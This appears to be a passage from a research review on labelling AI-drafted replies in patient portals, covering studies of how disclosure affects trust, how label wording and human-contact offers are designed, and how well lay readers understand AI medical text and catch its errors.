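Whether the AI agrees with the clinician can also affect how patients see the clinician. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State-led experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation more credible to participants, while disagreement made them more uncertain about the medicine and more inclined to think the doctor lazy. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like.

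The result suggests that patients don't automatically give clinicians credit for checking, though it is a little unfair to call a doctor lazy for seeking a second opinion. Clinicians substantially rewrite many of the AI drafts they use, but patients never see those disagreements. A portal that displayed the draft beside the final reply would show them, but it might also make a careful clinician look unsure. The researchers suggest explaining why the AI might have disagreed, for example because its data came mostly from patients unlike the one receiving the message.

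Semancik (2026), in *Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship*, reports an experiment in which Ohio University researchers gave 655 online participants scenarios about doctors and AI. Participants placed more trust in doctors who were more open about how they used AI. This is consistent with the advertising experiments if people prefer that their doctor not use AI, which the advertisements measured, but want to be told if the doctor does, which the Ohio scenarios measured.

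### Which explanations researchers have tested

Disclosed AI use may lower trust because patients think the clinician made less effort. Rae's readers rated writers who used AI as making less effort, and some participants at Penn State thought the doctor was lazy. But lower trust could also make people assume less effort, or a general dislike of AI could lower both. A more direct test would keep the AI label and vary the effort, for example by telling some patients that Ellis spent four minutes on the reply and others that he spent 20 seconds.

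Patients may also take AI use as a sign that the clinician lacks skill. *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians saw colleagues who relied on AI as less competent, though the penalty was somewhat smaller when the colleague used AI only for verification. So the penalty can't come only from patients' ignorance of medicine. Competence ratings were also lower in the 2026 advertising experiment. Reis and colleagues suggest that people suspect the doctor of "outsourcing" clinical judgement, but they did not test this explanation.

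Patients may also trust the clinician less because they fear losing personal attention. Schaffernak and colleagues measured this fear by asking participants whether the provider would overlook the patient's unique circumstances. The fear was greatest in the version of the story with the lowest trust. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because participants answered the questions about trust and fear after reading the same story. In the first experiment, the effect on this fear was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had misread how the doctor used AI.

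The timing experiment comes closer to testing a cause. The software suggested a diagnosis in both versions and only the order changed, so the recovery in trust supports the idea that people worry about doctors relying too heavily on AI. This evidence is not conclusive, because a doctor who makes an assessment first also appears to work harder. In the Ohio experiment, trust did not rise, and sometimes fell, when the AI was more accurate. One of the researchers, Gaurav Bansal, suspects that people expect doctors to stop thinking for themselves when a tool is very good.

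The most thorough test of why disclosing AI use lowers trust comes from outside medicine. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments on people and organisations that disclosed AI use. Disclosure lowered trust, and several of the experiments supported the explanation that people saw the work as less legitimate, meaning less in keeping with what they expect of someone in that role. If this also explains patients' reactions, the loss of trust should shrink as AI drafting becomes an ordinary part of a clinician's job. In that case, reassuring patients about accuracy might not help much, because an accurate message may still not be what they expected from their clinician.

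### A clinician the patient already knows

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging doctors they had never met. The advertisements introduced unfamiliar doctors, and Schaffernak and colleagues set their stories in a new clinic or had the regular doctor away on leave so that participants' feelings about their own doctors wouldn't affect the results.

A single fact about a stranger can strongly affect our opinion of them because we know little else. Dana has met Ellis, and perhaps he once spotted a problem that another clinician had missed. Because she already knows other things about him, learning that he uses AI should change her opinion less. Reis and colleagues expect the penalty to be weaker in practice for this reason. Some outcomes, such as how far she would travel to see an unknown doctor, hardly apply to her.

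Two patients interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* differed on whether they wanted to know about AI use. One, who trusted his physician, saw no benefit in being told: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." The other wanted to know whether AI had influenced his physician's opinion. Both men were discussing diagnosis, where patients already expect doctors to use machines. A personal reply is different because the patient may value it partly as a sign that the clinician was thinking about her.

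For that reason, the penalty could also be larger for a familiar clinician. Dana may have taken Ellis's earlier messages as evidence that he remembers her, and she has no such history with a stranger. If she learns that software drafted some of those messages, she may revise her view of the whole relationship. This would affect her sense of his warmth more than of his competence, which she judges by what she has seen him do.

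Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* said they would consider how deep their relationship with a patient is when deciding when and how to disclose AI use. That may be sensible in a conversation, but an automatic label can't be adjusted this way, and if each clinician chose whether to disclose, some patients would never find out that AI was used.

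A fairly simple experiment could test whether knowing the clinician changes how much an AI label reduces trust. Researchers could ask patients to imagine a reply, with or without the label, from either their own named clinician or one they have never met, and compare the drop in trust between the two groups. The replies would still be imagined, but patients in the first group would have a real relationship with the clinician.

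### Being found out later

Disclosing AI use lowers trust, but silence may also lower it if patients find out some other way. Many patients do not yet know that their clinicians use AI. AARP cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, while its own research found that only 19% of adults aged 50 and over believed their providers did, and only 9% said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care.

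Schilke and Reimann directly compared the loss of trust when people disclose their AI use with the loss when somebody else exposes it, though not in patients. In their experiments, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% after they learned of AI grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% after disclosure (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

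Even so, disclosing may not be the better way to protect trust, because every patient who reads a label may react to it, while only some would ever find out about unlabelled drafts. Suppose a label lowers each patient's trust in Ellis by 0.2 points, close to the drop in the 2025 experiment, and finding out about an unlabelled draft lowers it by 0.5 points, a figure invented for illustration. Leaving drafts unlabelled then preserves more trust on average as long as fewer than 40% of his patients find out (0.2 ÷ 0.5). If finding out lowers trust by only 0.25 points, the threshold rises to 80%. A health system would therefore need to know how much more trust falls when patients find out on their own than when they read a label.

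The calculation also treats discoveries as separate events, but one newspaper article could inform thousands of patients on the same morning. A patient might also learn about the AI and an error together, as Dana would if her throat swelled and she found out during the clinic's investigation that a model had drafted the reply. She might reasonably conclude that the clinic had hidden the AI's role to avoid questions about the error.

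No experiment appears to have measured how much trust patients lose when they later discover undisclosed AI use. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to learn that she had been corresponding with a chatbot, and lists the effect of not disclosing as an open question. Her case is also more extreme than Dana's, since no human had written to her. Until someone measures this loss, a health system can't justify silence by pointing to the lower ratings that labeled messages would get, or promise its clinicians that disclosure will preserve at least as much trust as it loses.

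Health systems that already send AI-drafted messages without labelling them could supply some of the missing evidence. If one of them decided to tell its patients, it could do so clinic by clinic in random order and survey patients' trust in their own clinicians throughout. Patients who had not yet been told would serve as the comparison group. The study would measure the effect of a late admission by the health system, which is probably milder than the effect of exposure by a journalist, but it would involve real patients and clinicians they know.

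## Writing the label and offering a human contact

A clinic that decides to tell Dana about the AI still has to write the notice. It can describe what the software did, what Ellis did, or both, in a line or a paragraph placed above or below the reply. The clinic also has to decide whether to include a way to reach a person. Patients have ranked some possible wordings, and researchers have compared short and long notices among people reading the news, but almost nobody has tested offering a human contact.

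### The wording Duke's patients liked best

After their main survey, Cavalier and colleagues asked respondents to rank five wordings of the disclosure, and 893 did. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The researchers wrote that Duke was adopting it.

The favourite wording looks less dominant in the full rankings. The table splits each wording into the doctor's part and the software's part. The average ranks, where 1 is best and 5 is worst, are calculated from the rounded shares in Cavalier and colleagues' supplement.

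| What the doctor did | What the software did | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the message | Gave "support", as "automated tools" | 33% | 18% | 2.69 |
| Reviewed and edited the message | Helped with the editing, as "automated tools" | 18% | 8% | 2.73 |
| Reviewed and edited the message | Helped to draft it, as "automated tools" | 15% | 12% | 2.85 |
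| Checked the message for accuracy | Helped to create it, as "text generation software" | 25% | 27% | 3.08 |
| Reviewed and edited the message | Helped with the editing, as "artificial intelligence" | 9% | 35% | 3.65 |

The favourite wording is practically tied with the one saying that automated tools helped with the editing. Fewer people ranked the editing wording first, but hardly anyone ranked it last.

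Cavalier and colleagues note that the favourite wording was also the shortest, and take this as support for brief disclosures. But the longest wording, which mentioned text generation software, had the second-highest share of first-place rankings. The favourite was also the only one that described the doctor as writing the message, which may be what people liked about it.

The term "artificial intelligence" seems to have put people off. Two of the wordings are nearly the same, except that the doctor edits with "automated tools" in one and "artificial intelligence" in the other. 8% of people ranked the first wording last, compared with 35% for the second. Their endings also differ slightly (a better "care experience" in the first, more effective care in the second), so the term may not explain the whole gap.

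The survey can't show which wording is most informative, because respondents ranked the wordings by how comfortable they felt with Dr. T's use of automated tools. A patient may well feel most comfortable with the wording that tells her least about the AI.

The favourite label would be accurate if Ellis had written the reply himself and used software to proofread it. It is misleading for the reply he sent, because a model wrote most of it, and plainly wrong for a draft that a clinician sends unedited, as many physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation. Even if people who sign a letter adopt it as their own, whoever typed it, a clinic can tell patients that Ellis is responsible for the message without telling them that he wrote it.

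Of the five wordings, the one in which automated tools helped draft the message and the doctor reviewed and edited it best describes what Ellis did. Its average rank was only 0.16 places behind the favourite's, and fewer people ranked it last. Duke could probably have chosen it without making patients much less comfortable.

Duke's main experiment also used the wording about text generation software as its AI label. The label named Dr. T as the person who checked the message, so the small drop in satisfaction is the effect of a label that mentions both the AI and Dr. T. A label that named only the AI might have lowered satisfaction further.

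### Describing the software's part

Patients who know that a provider has used AI often don't know what it did. In the June 2026 Pew survey, Yam and colleagues asked people who said a provider had used AI in their care how well they understood its use. Only 22% said extremely or very well, while 32% said not too well or not at all.

Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked patients and family members what they would want to know. In a single two-hour session, 17 people discussed five uses of AI in small groups. In the scenario about portal messages, a patient opens the portal after some lab work and finds a chatbot that reviews all her records and offers opinions. Participants rated their comfort with this at 3.68 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.24 for software that takes notes during a visit and 1.68 for a virtual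 human that delivers a diagnosis.

Participants wanted the portal to show clearly which text came from the AI and which came from a clinician. One said, "I want to know upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results." Participants were generally happy for AI to do simple tasks, but less comfortable with it interpreting results or making recommendations without a clinician's input.

The group was small and highly educated (11 of the 17 had a graduate degree), and the chatbot in the scenario had no clinician editing its messages. Still, the participant's distinction is useful for a label. If software writes that Dana's potassium is 5.3 and the normal range ends at 5.0, she can compare this with the lab report, but she has no way to check an added statement that the result is nothing to worry about. The interpretation in Ellis's reply (the pill is probably causing the cough) and the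 recommendation (keep taking it) both came from the model. Dana can't learn this from the phrase "automated tools", which could equally describe a spelling checker.

News organisations face the same problem. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use* reproduces a notice from KXAN, an American television station. In it, the station explains that its journalists gathered all the facts, AI helped convert the article into another format, and staff edited and approved the result. An honest notice for Dana would be less reassuring, because in her case the AI supplied the substance.

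### Describing the clinician's part

A label that mentions only the AI can also mislead. According to *More Human or More AI* (2026), readers who see a bare "AI-generated" label assume that no human was involved. The paper is about journalism, but a patient could easily make the same assumption and ignore advice that her clinician had considered carefully.

People also care a lot about human involvement. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Adding that the patient's own clinician had verified the results made participants 15.5 percentage points more likely to trust the device and 17.9 points more likely to use it. Among people aged 55 and over, the increases were 23.4 and 30.1 points. Older people also use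 portals heavily. Dartmouth reports that 65% of the messages its researchers studied came from people over 55.

Patients may trust a reviewed message more even when the review was poor. Zhu and colleagues varied the app's accuracy separately from the information about the clinician, so the increases they found are averages across more and less accurate versions of the app. Dana might likewise be reassured to read that Ellis had reviewed the reply she received, even though he had missed the warning. Claiming that he "checked for accuracy" would make this worse, because she might think he had confirmed the advice was right. "Read and edited" is better wording because it describes something he did.

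Even the order in which a label credits the human and the AI can matter. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 US adults to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw one of four labels on all the comments, or no label. These are the average ratings of the flawed comments, on a scale from 1 to 5:

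| Label | Rated logic of flawed comments |
| --- | --- |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The sound comments scored about the same under every label. In an exploratory analysis, participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas refined by a human. Ellis's reply is closer to the second, but Duke's favourite wording would lead patients to imagine the first. If patients react as these participants did, that wording could make them less critical of advice that came from a model.

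That is a reason to put the AI's drafting first in the label, but the experiment was quite unlike reading a portal message. Participants had just been introduced to fallacies and were looking for them. A fallacy is also visible on the page, whereas Dana would have to notice an omission, which she might miss under any label.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found a similar conflict between liking and caution among community health workers in India. They preferred a chatbot presented as a friend and fellow worker to one presented as the health department's, but were more likely to accept the friendly chatbot's answers uncritically. The health department framing slowed them down and helped protect them from errors. A clinic that chooses its label by popularity could unknowingly make patients less cautious in the same way.

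### Length and position

A label that describes both parts properly takes more than a few words, but a longer notice can lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles in a laboratory with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. Trust was about the same with the one-line notice as with none, but the detailed notice lowered it. Participants checked sources more often with the one-line notice than with none, and most often with the detailed one.

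A clinic might benefit if patients trusted its messages a little less and checked them a little more, provided that they checked the right ones. The experiment doesn't settle this, and interviews suggested that people checked sources mainly because the topic interested them. Participants also always read the articles without a notice before the ones with a notice, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change.

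The detailed notice listed the AI's tasks, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Any of these could have lowered trust, including the address, because asking readers to report errors reminds them that the article may contain some.

About two thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed notice, and most of those who preferred one line wanted a way to see more. A portal could show one sentence about the AI and the clinician, with a link to a fuller explanation. *More Human or More AI* also favours giving the basic facts first and the details on request.

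Patients shouldn't have to follow the link to find anything they need urgently. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers* (2026), a position paper on AI notices in the news, warns that readers may scroll past a detailed notice, or take its presence as a sign of openness without reading it. A clinic should therefore put its phone number in the message itself.

None of these studies tested where a notice should go in a portal message. Prajod and colleagues put theirs at the top and told participants to read it, which no clinic can do. It seems sensible to split the notice, with the AI disclosure above the advice and the contact details below. Dana needs to know about the AI before she reads the advice so she can take it into account, but she is more likely to want a phone number afterward.

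### Five steps from a doubt to an answer

A phone number protects Dana only if she doubts the reply, sees the instructions, makes the effort to call, reaches someone qualified and gets an answer in time.

Doubt is the hardest, because Ellis's reply to Dana is fluent, kind and correct as far as it goes. The label may even make her less likely to use the contact, because in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, information about a clinician's oversight was among the details that reduced people's doubts about the device. One remedy is to replace "call if you have questions about this message", which helps only a patient who suspects the text, with "call if you notice a new symptom", which also helps one who trusts it completely. Dana would then know to call about her swelling lips even if she trusted the reply.

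A patient may not see the instructions when she needs them. She might read the reply the evening it arrives and notice swelling days later, when the message is several screens down in her portal. If every message ends with the same small print, she may have stopped reading it. Researchers at Dartmouth suggest designing portals with older people in mind. For a notice, that would mean large type and a phone number she can tap to call.

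Calling also takes effort, and some clinics discourage it. Slides from Duke (2025) compare a GPT-4 draft with the reply a practice sent instead. The draft said the team would be happy to discuss the patient's concerns at an appointment. The reply also told the patient to raise other concerns in person or by video, but added that after any misuse of messages the clinic "may terminate your MyChart privileges". A patient who received that reply might hesitate to report a swollen lip in another message.

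Software can reduce the effort. Vanderbilt Health is introducing an AI assistant in its portal that asks patients a few follow-up questions about their concern and helps them write to the care team. If it asked Dana about swelling, it could uncover what Ellis's reply left out. But she would be going through another AI to reach a human, and it might ask the wrong questions.

Whoever answers must be able to recognise the problem. A receptionist might be enough to satisfy California's law but may not know that lisinopril can cause swelling. UI Health's *Automatically Generated Messages in MyChart*, a page for patients of a Chicago hospital, offers no contact except a link for submitting questions or comments. It mentions exploring AI tools "in a safe and controlled manner" but leaves out what they write and who checks it. If Dana instead replies to Ellis's message, the drafting tool may produce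 another draft, and Ellis may be inclined to repeat the advice he has already approved. A nurse who asks Dana about her symptoms from scratch would be a better check.

Finally, the answer may come too late. Even after Emory's improvements, the average message there stayed open for more than two days, and swelling in the throat needs treatment sooner than that. A clinic that offers only a portal reply or a weekday phone line needs to tell patients whom to contact at other times. In an emergency, patients should call 911 rather than the clinic.

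The chance that the contact works is the product of the chances of completing each of the five steps, measured among patients who completed the previous step. In an invented example, 30% of patients with a faulty reply doubt it, 60% of those see the instructions, 70% of those call, 80% of the callers reach someone qualified, and 70% of those get an answer in time. The contact then helps about 7% of the patients who need it (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.70).

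If the clinic staffed its phone line so that every caller promptly reached a nurse, the figure would rise to about 13%. If it instead gave every patient a reason to call that didn't depend on doubt, the figure would rise to about 24%. With other numbers, better staffing could help more, so a clinic would need to find out where its own patients give up.

### No trial has isolated the effect of human contact

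No published trial appears to have varied only whether AI-drafted portal messages offer a human contact. The same seems true of health chatbots, where the equivalent is a handoff from the software to a person. How such an offer affects trust and safety is therefore unknown.

Duke's experiment unintentionally came close to testing the offer of a human contact. All three of the model's replies included an invitation to get in touch again. The physicians' reply about the refill had no such invitation, but in their reply about nausea they asked the patient to report back if the advice didn't help. These invitations might explain some of the preference for the model's text, but the replies also differed in length, tone and detail. None of the invitations included a phone number.

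The best evidence on human involvement comes from *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,000 US adults chose between imaginary visits where AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The presence of a clinician raised the probability of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points, about as much as learning that the AI performed as well as a general practitioner rather than worse (19.1 points). However, a clinician in the room can correct the AI unprompted, whereas a patient given a phone number has to start the correction herself.

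Research on chatbots has mostly examined features other than the label and the offer of a human contact. *A randomized factorial experiment* compared personas, such as a primary care doctor and a cancer survivor, for a chatbot that encourages Black women to have breast cancer screening. In *Evaluation of a Clinical Protocol–Guided Chatbot to Support Telecarers in Diabetes Management*, patients wanted the chatbot to supplement their human carers, not replace them, but the study had only seven patients and did not compare the chatbot with one that offered no human contact.

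Surveys find that people want a human involved. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of adults in the Pew survey were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Respondents were generally open to AI handling medical tasks, but largely only with human oversight. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical trials, found that patients trusted humans working alone the most and AI working alone the least. These surveys don't show whether people who want a human involved would contact one at the right moment.

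A clinic still has good reason to include a phone number. It costs little to print, and patients can call it with questions the label raises. The main drawback is staff time, since many calls will be about replies that were fine. Until someone tests the number as a safeguard, a clinic can't rely on it to make up for weak review.

### Three notices for Dana

The notices below assume that Dana's clinic has a nurse line open at all hours. A clinic without one should not promise it. The first is for the reply that Ellis reviewed and edited:

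> An AI tool drafted this reply, including the medical advice. Ellis, your nurse practitioner, reviewed and edited it. If you notice a new symptom, or the advice doesn't seem to fit you, call our nurse line at [number], day or night. In an emergency, call 911.

Dana can infer that the advice started with a model and that Ellis read it and changed something. She can't tell that his edits were trivial, so she will probably give him too much credit. The clinic could add to the label that he left the medical advice as drafted. Software can easily detect edits, but someone has to judge whether they changed the advice, and doing this for every message would take Ellis some of the time the draft saved.

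If Ellis had sent the draft as it was, the notice would change:

> An AI tool wrote this reply, including the medical advice. Ellis, your nurse practitioner, read it and sent it without changes. If you notice a new symptom, or the advice doesn't seem to fit you, call our 24-hour nurse line at [number]. In an emergency, call 911.

Now Dana knows that every word came from the model, including "I'm sorry about the cough." She still can't tell whether Ellis changed nothing because the draft was good or because he was in a hurry. An automatic notice has to distinguish this case from the previous one, because UC San Diego's phrase "reviewed and edited by", as Becker's Hospital Review quotes it, would be false for an unchanged draft. But the distinction could tempt clinicians to change a comma just to avoid the less flattering notice.

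The last notice is for a message that no clinician has seen, such as an automatic explanation of Dana's blood test. In California it would have to go at the beginning:

> Generative AI produced both the content and the wording of this explanation of your potassium result, and our system sent it automatically. No clinician has checked the explanation. The result itself comes from the laboratory. Before you change or stop any medicine, call our nurse line at [number], day or night. In an emergency, call 911.

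Dana can infer that nobody who knows her has considered what the result means for her. She can check the number against the lab report, but she shouldn't assume that the explanation covers every risk. It doesn't mention, for example, that lisinopril can raise potassium. She might reasonably guess that this message is less reliable than the one Ellis reviewed, but the notices describe only how each message was produced, and the reviewed one is missing a warning about her throat.

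## Do patients understand the reply and notice its errors?

Dana understood Ellis's reply, but she didn't notice that it lacked a warning about swelling. Making messages easier to understand won't necessarily help patients notice errors, and may make wrong advice easier to follow.

Language models can make medical text easier to understand, and at least one large experiment has tested this properly. Lay readers notice some errors in medical advice but miss many. No published study appears to show that an AI label helps them understand the advice or notice its errors.

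### Three ways to measure understanding

Researchers can calculate a readability score, ask people how well they understood a text, or test them with questions about it.

Readability formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease depend on the length of words and sentences, so "Keep taking the pill" and "Stop taking the pill" get the same score. A model could also improve a message's score by deleting a difficult but important sentence. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists lost nuance and shifts in meaning among the risks of simplifying scan reports, and notes that earlier studies often used readability as their main outcome. Many of the studies covered in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* relied on readability scores or experts' ratings, neither of which requires a patient to read the text.

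Asking patients is better, but they can be wrong about what they have understood. In *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, 18 of 20 patients said they understood GPT-4's version of a surgical report well or very well, and the same share said they understood the original poorly or very poorly. The new version clearly felt easier, but a patient who confidently misread it would also have said they understood it well.

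Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used all three measures in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*. They had ChatGPT rewrite five documents by physicians for a reading age of about 11 or 12. They then randomly assigned each of 576 people at a German university hospital to read one document, either original or rewritten, and answer multiple-choice questions about it.

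Readers of the rewritten documents answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for the originals. The gains were largest for the discharge summary (from 61.8% to 88.7%) and the MRI report (from 53.7% to 80.3%). Correct answers for the pathology report rose only from 51.3% to 61.2%, which could be due to chance. Yet patients rated the rewritten pathology report as much clearer than the original, so a hospital that asked only about clarity would not have learned that they still got almost four in ten answers wrong.

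The gain would probably be smaller for a reply like Ellis's. Physicians wrote the original documents for other physicians, while his reply is already in plain language. Stephan and colleagues generated ten versions of each document and used one they had confirmed was complete, so the experiment did not test how well people understand an incomplete text. About a quarter of the participants did not finish the questions.

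A randomised trial, *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, also found that patients understood an AI-simplified report better than the radiologist's version. Such trials are still rare. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) found 14 studies of chatbots in communication between doctors and patients, and 11 of them evaluated only the text. No study seems to have tested how well patients understand AI-drafted portal replies, or compared tested understanding with and without an AI label. There is little reason to expect a label to have a large effect on understanding, since it doesn't explain the medical content.

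### UC San Diego's portal assistant

In the summer of 2025, UC San Diego Health tried out an assistant that answers patients' questions about their test results. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 131 adults who used it with their own results in a test version of the portal. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, with instructions to write at a sixth-grade level and never invent results.

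Participants gave the system an average of 81.0 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on ease of use. About 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. These are good results for software, but the researchers did not test what participants had understood. They reviewed some answers for accuracy at the start, but did not log the answers participants received or check them systematically for errors.

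One patient asked the assistant how worried to be about some colon polyps. The benign tissue was reassuring, but the size of one polyp still called for follow-up. A patient who asks only whether to worry might never learn about the follow-up, and could still find the assistant very easy to use. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that patients may need help knowing what to ask.

The participants were volunteers with an average age of 60, and 82% had a college degree. Those without a degree were more eager to use the assistant again. They may benefit most from it but may find its mistakes harder to spot, so testing their understanding would be especially useful. Epic, which employs some of the researchers, has since begun testing the assistant on thousands of simulated conversations. This could improve its accuracy, but it can't show how well real patients understand the replies.

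### Lay readers trusted inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) examined how lay readers react to inaccurate AI answers. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and used GPT-3 to generate answers to the same questions. One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and needs a drain. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers are easy to read, and someone who doesn't know where the air comes from has no good way to choose between them.

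Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" scoring 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "no" 1. The researchers classed answers that scored at least 10 out of 12 as high accuracy (56%) and the rest as low accuracy (44%). They then selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 doctors' answers. In each of three experiments, about 100 online participants read ten question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from these 90.

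In one experiment, 98 participants guessed who had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly what chance would produce, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. But evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* recognised nearly every chatbot answer about medicines. Length may have helped them, because those chatbot answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. In the HealthTap experiments, answers of all three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words.

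In another experiment, 96 participants rated the answers without being told who wrote them. They imagined they were the patient and had asked their own doctor. The table shows the share of answers they judged valid and their average agreement with the other statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Participants' response | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
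| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| I understand the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| The answer is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| The answer is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. They said they understood the low-accuracy answers better than the doctors', even though both had similar readability scores. Patients can understand an answer without being able to tell whether it is right.

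The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks. "Low accuracy" doesn't always mean wrong, since an answer that three physicians rated "maybe" and one rated "yes" scores only 9. Those four physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. So some of the low-accuracy answers may have been fine. The researchers also didn't sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, and some of those may have been poor.

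It is fairer to judge the readers by whether they could tell low-accuracy AI answers from high-accuracy ones. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones as invalid, which suggests at most a weak ability to tell them apart. Shekar and colleagues go further and warn that participants were ready to follow potentially harmful advice, but the physicians graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and strength, not harm. An inaccurate answer that sends someone to a doctor unnecessarily is much less dangerous than one that wrongly tells them to stay at home.

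GPT-3 is also far weaker than the models clinics use now, but that affects how many answers are inaccurate more than how well lay readers spot the inaccurate ones.

### Labels changed trust in the accurate answers

The remaining experiment tested labels. At the start, each of 100 participants read that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a "Doctor assisted by A.I." The researchers assigned these labels at random, regardless of who had written the answers.

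The labels had little effect on most ratings, including understanding and willingness to follow the advice, but they did affect trust. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor than when it named AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The label also affected trust in the doctors' own answers, but the researchers detected no effect on trust in the low-accuracy AI answers.

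The "AI" label somewhat reduced trust in the good answers and had no detectable effect on trust in the bad ones, which is the opposite of what calibrated reliance would require. The "Doctor assisted by A.I." label, which describes Ellis's reply most accurately, did no better.

The result is too uncertain to show that labels backfire. Only about 33 people saw each label, and each read about three low-accuracy answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in trust. Finding an effect for one kind of answer and none for another also doesn't establish that the two effects differ. Still, this is the most direct test of a label on inaccurate medical answers among these studies, and it provides no evidence that a label helps people notice errors.

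### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Readers did better in a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. Each problem had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. These are the reactions to the inaccurate answers when participants were asked whether the advice was accurate:

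| Inaccurate answer about | Disagreed that it was accurate | Neutral | Agreed that it was accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| A child's high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| A rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |

On average, 58% of participants rejected an inaccurate answer and 14% rejected an accurate one. Participants could tell the two apart to a useful degree, but more than a third accepted the wrong advice about the headache.

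The wording of the answers probably explains much of the difference between topics. The inaccurate answer about heartburn told the user to ignore it and said that "Heartburn is never dangerous," an absolute claim that few people would believe. The one about the headache attributed it to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water, which sounds reasonable. Participants rejected the chest pain answer less often than the ones about heartburn and a rash, contrary to Denecke and Gabarron's suggestion that false reassurance is easier to spot for well-known emergencies such as chest pain.

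The survey may also have made the task easier than it is in a portal. Participants knew that a chatbot had written the answers. They also all saw the answers in the same order, so an accurate answer about chest pain may have helped them reject a bad one, whereas a patient normally gets only one reply. The researchers also judged which answers were inaccurate without asking a clinician.

Some answers included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the advice did not replace a professional's opinion. Of the five inaccurate answers, only the one about heartburn had a disclaimer, and 88.7% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after reading it. Nearly as many said so about the rash answer, which had no disclaimer. The answers also differed in content and tone, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, but people didn't need one to doubt advice that sounded wrong.

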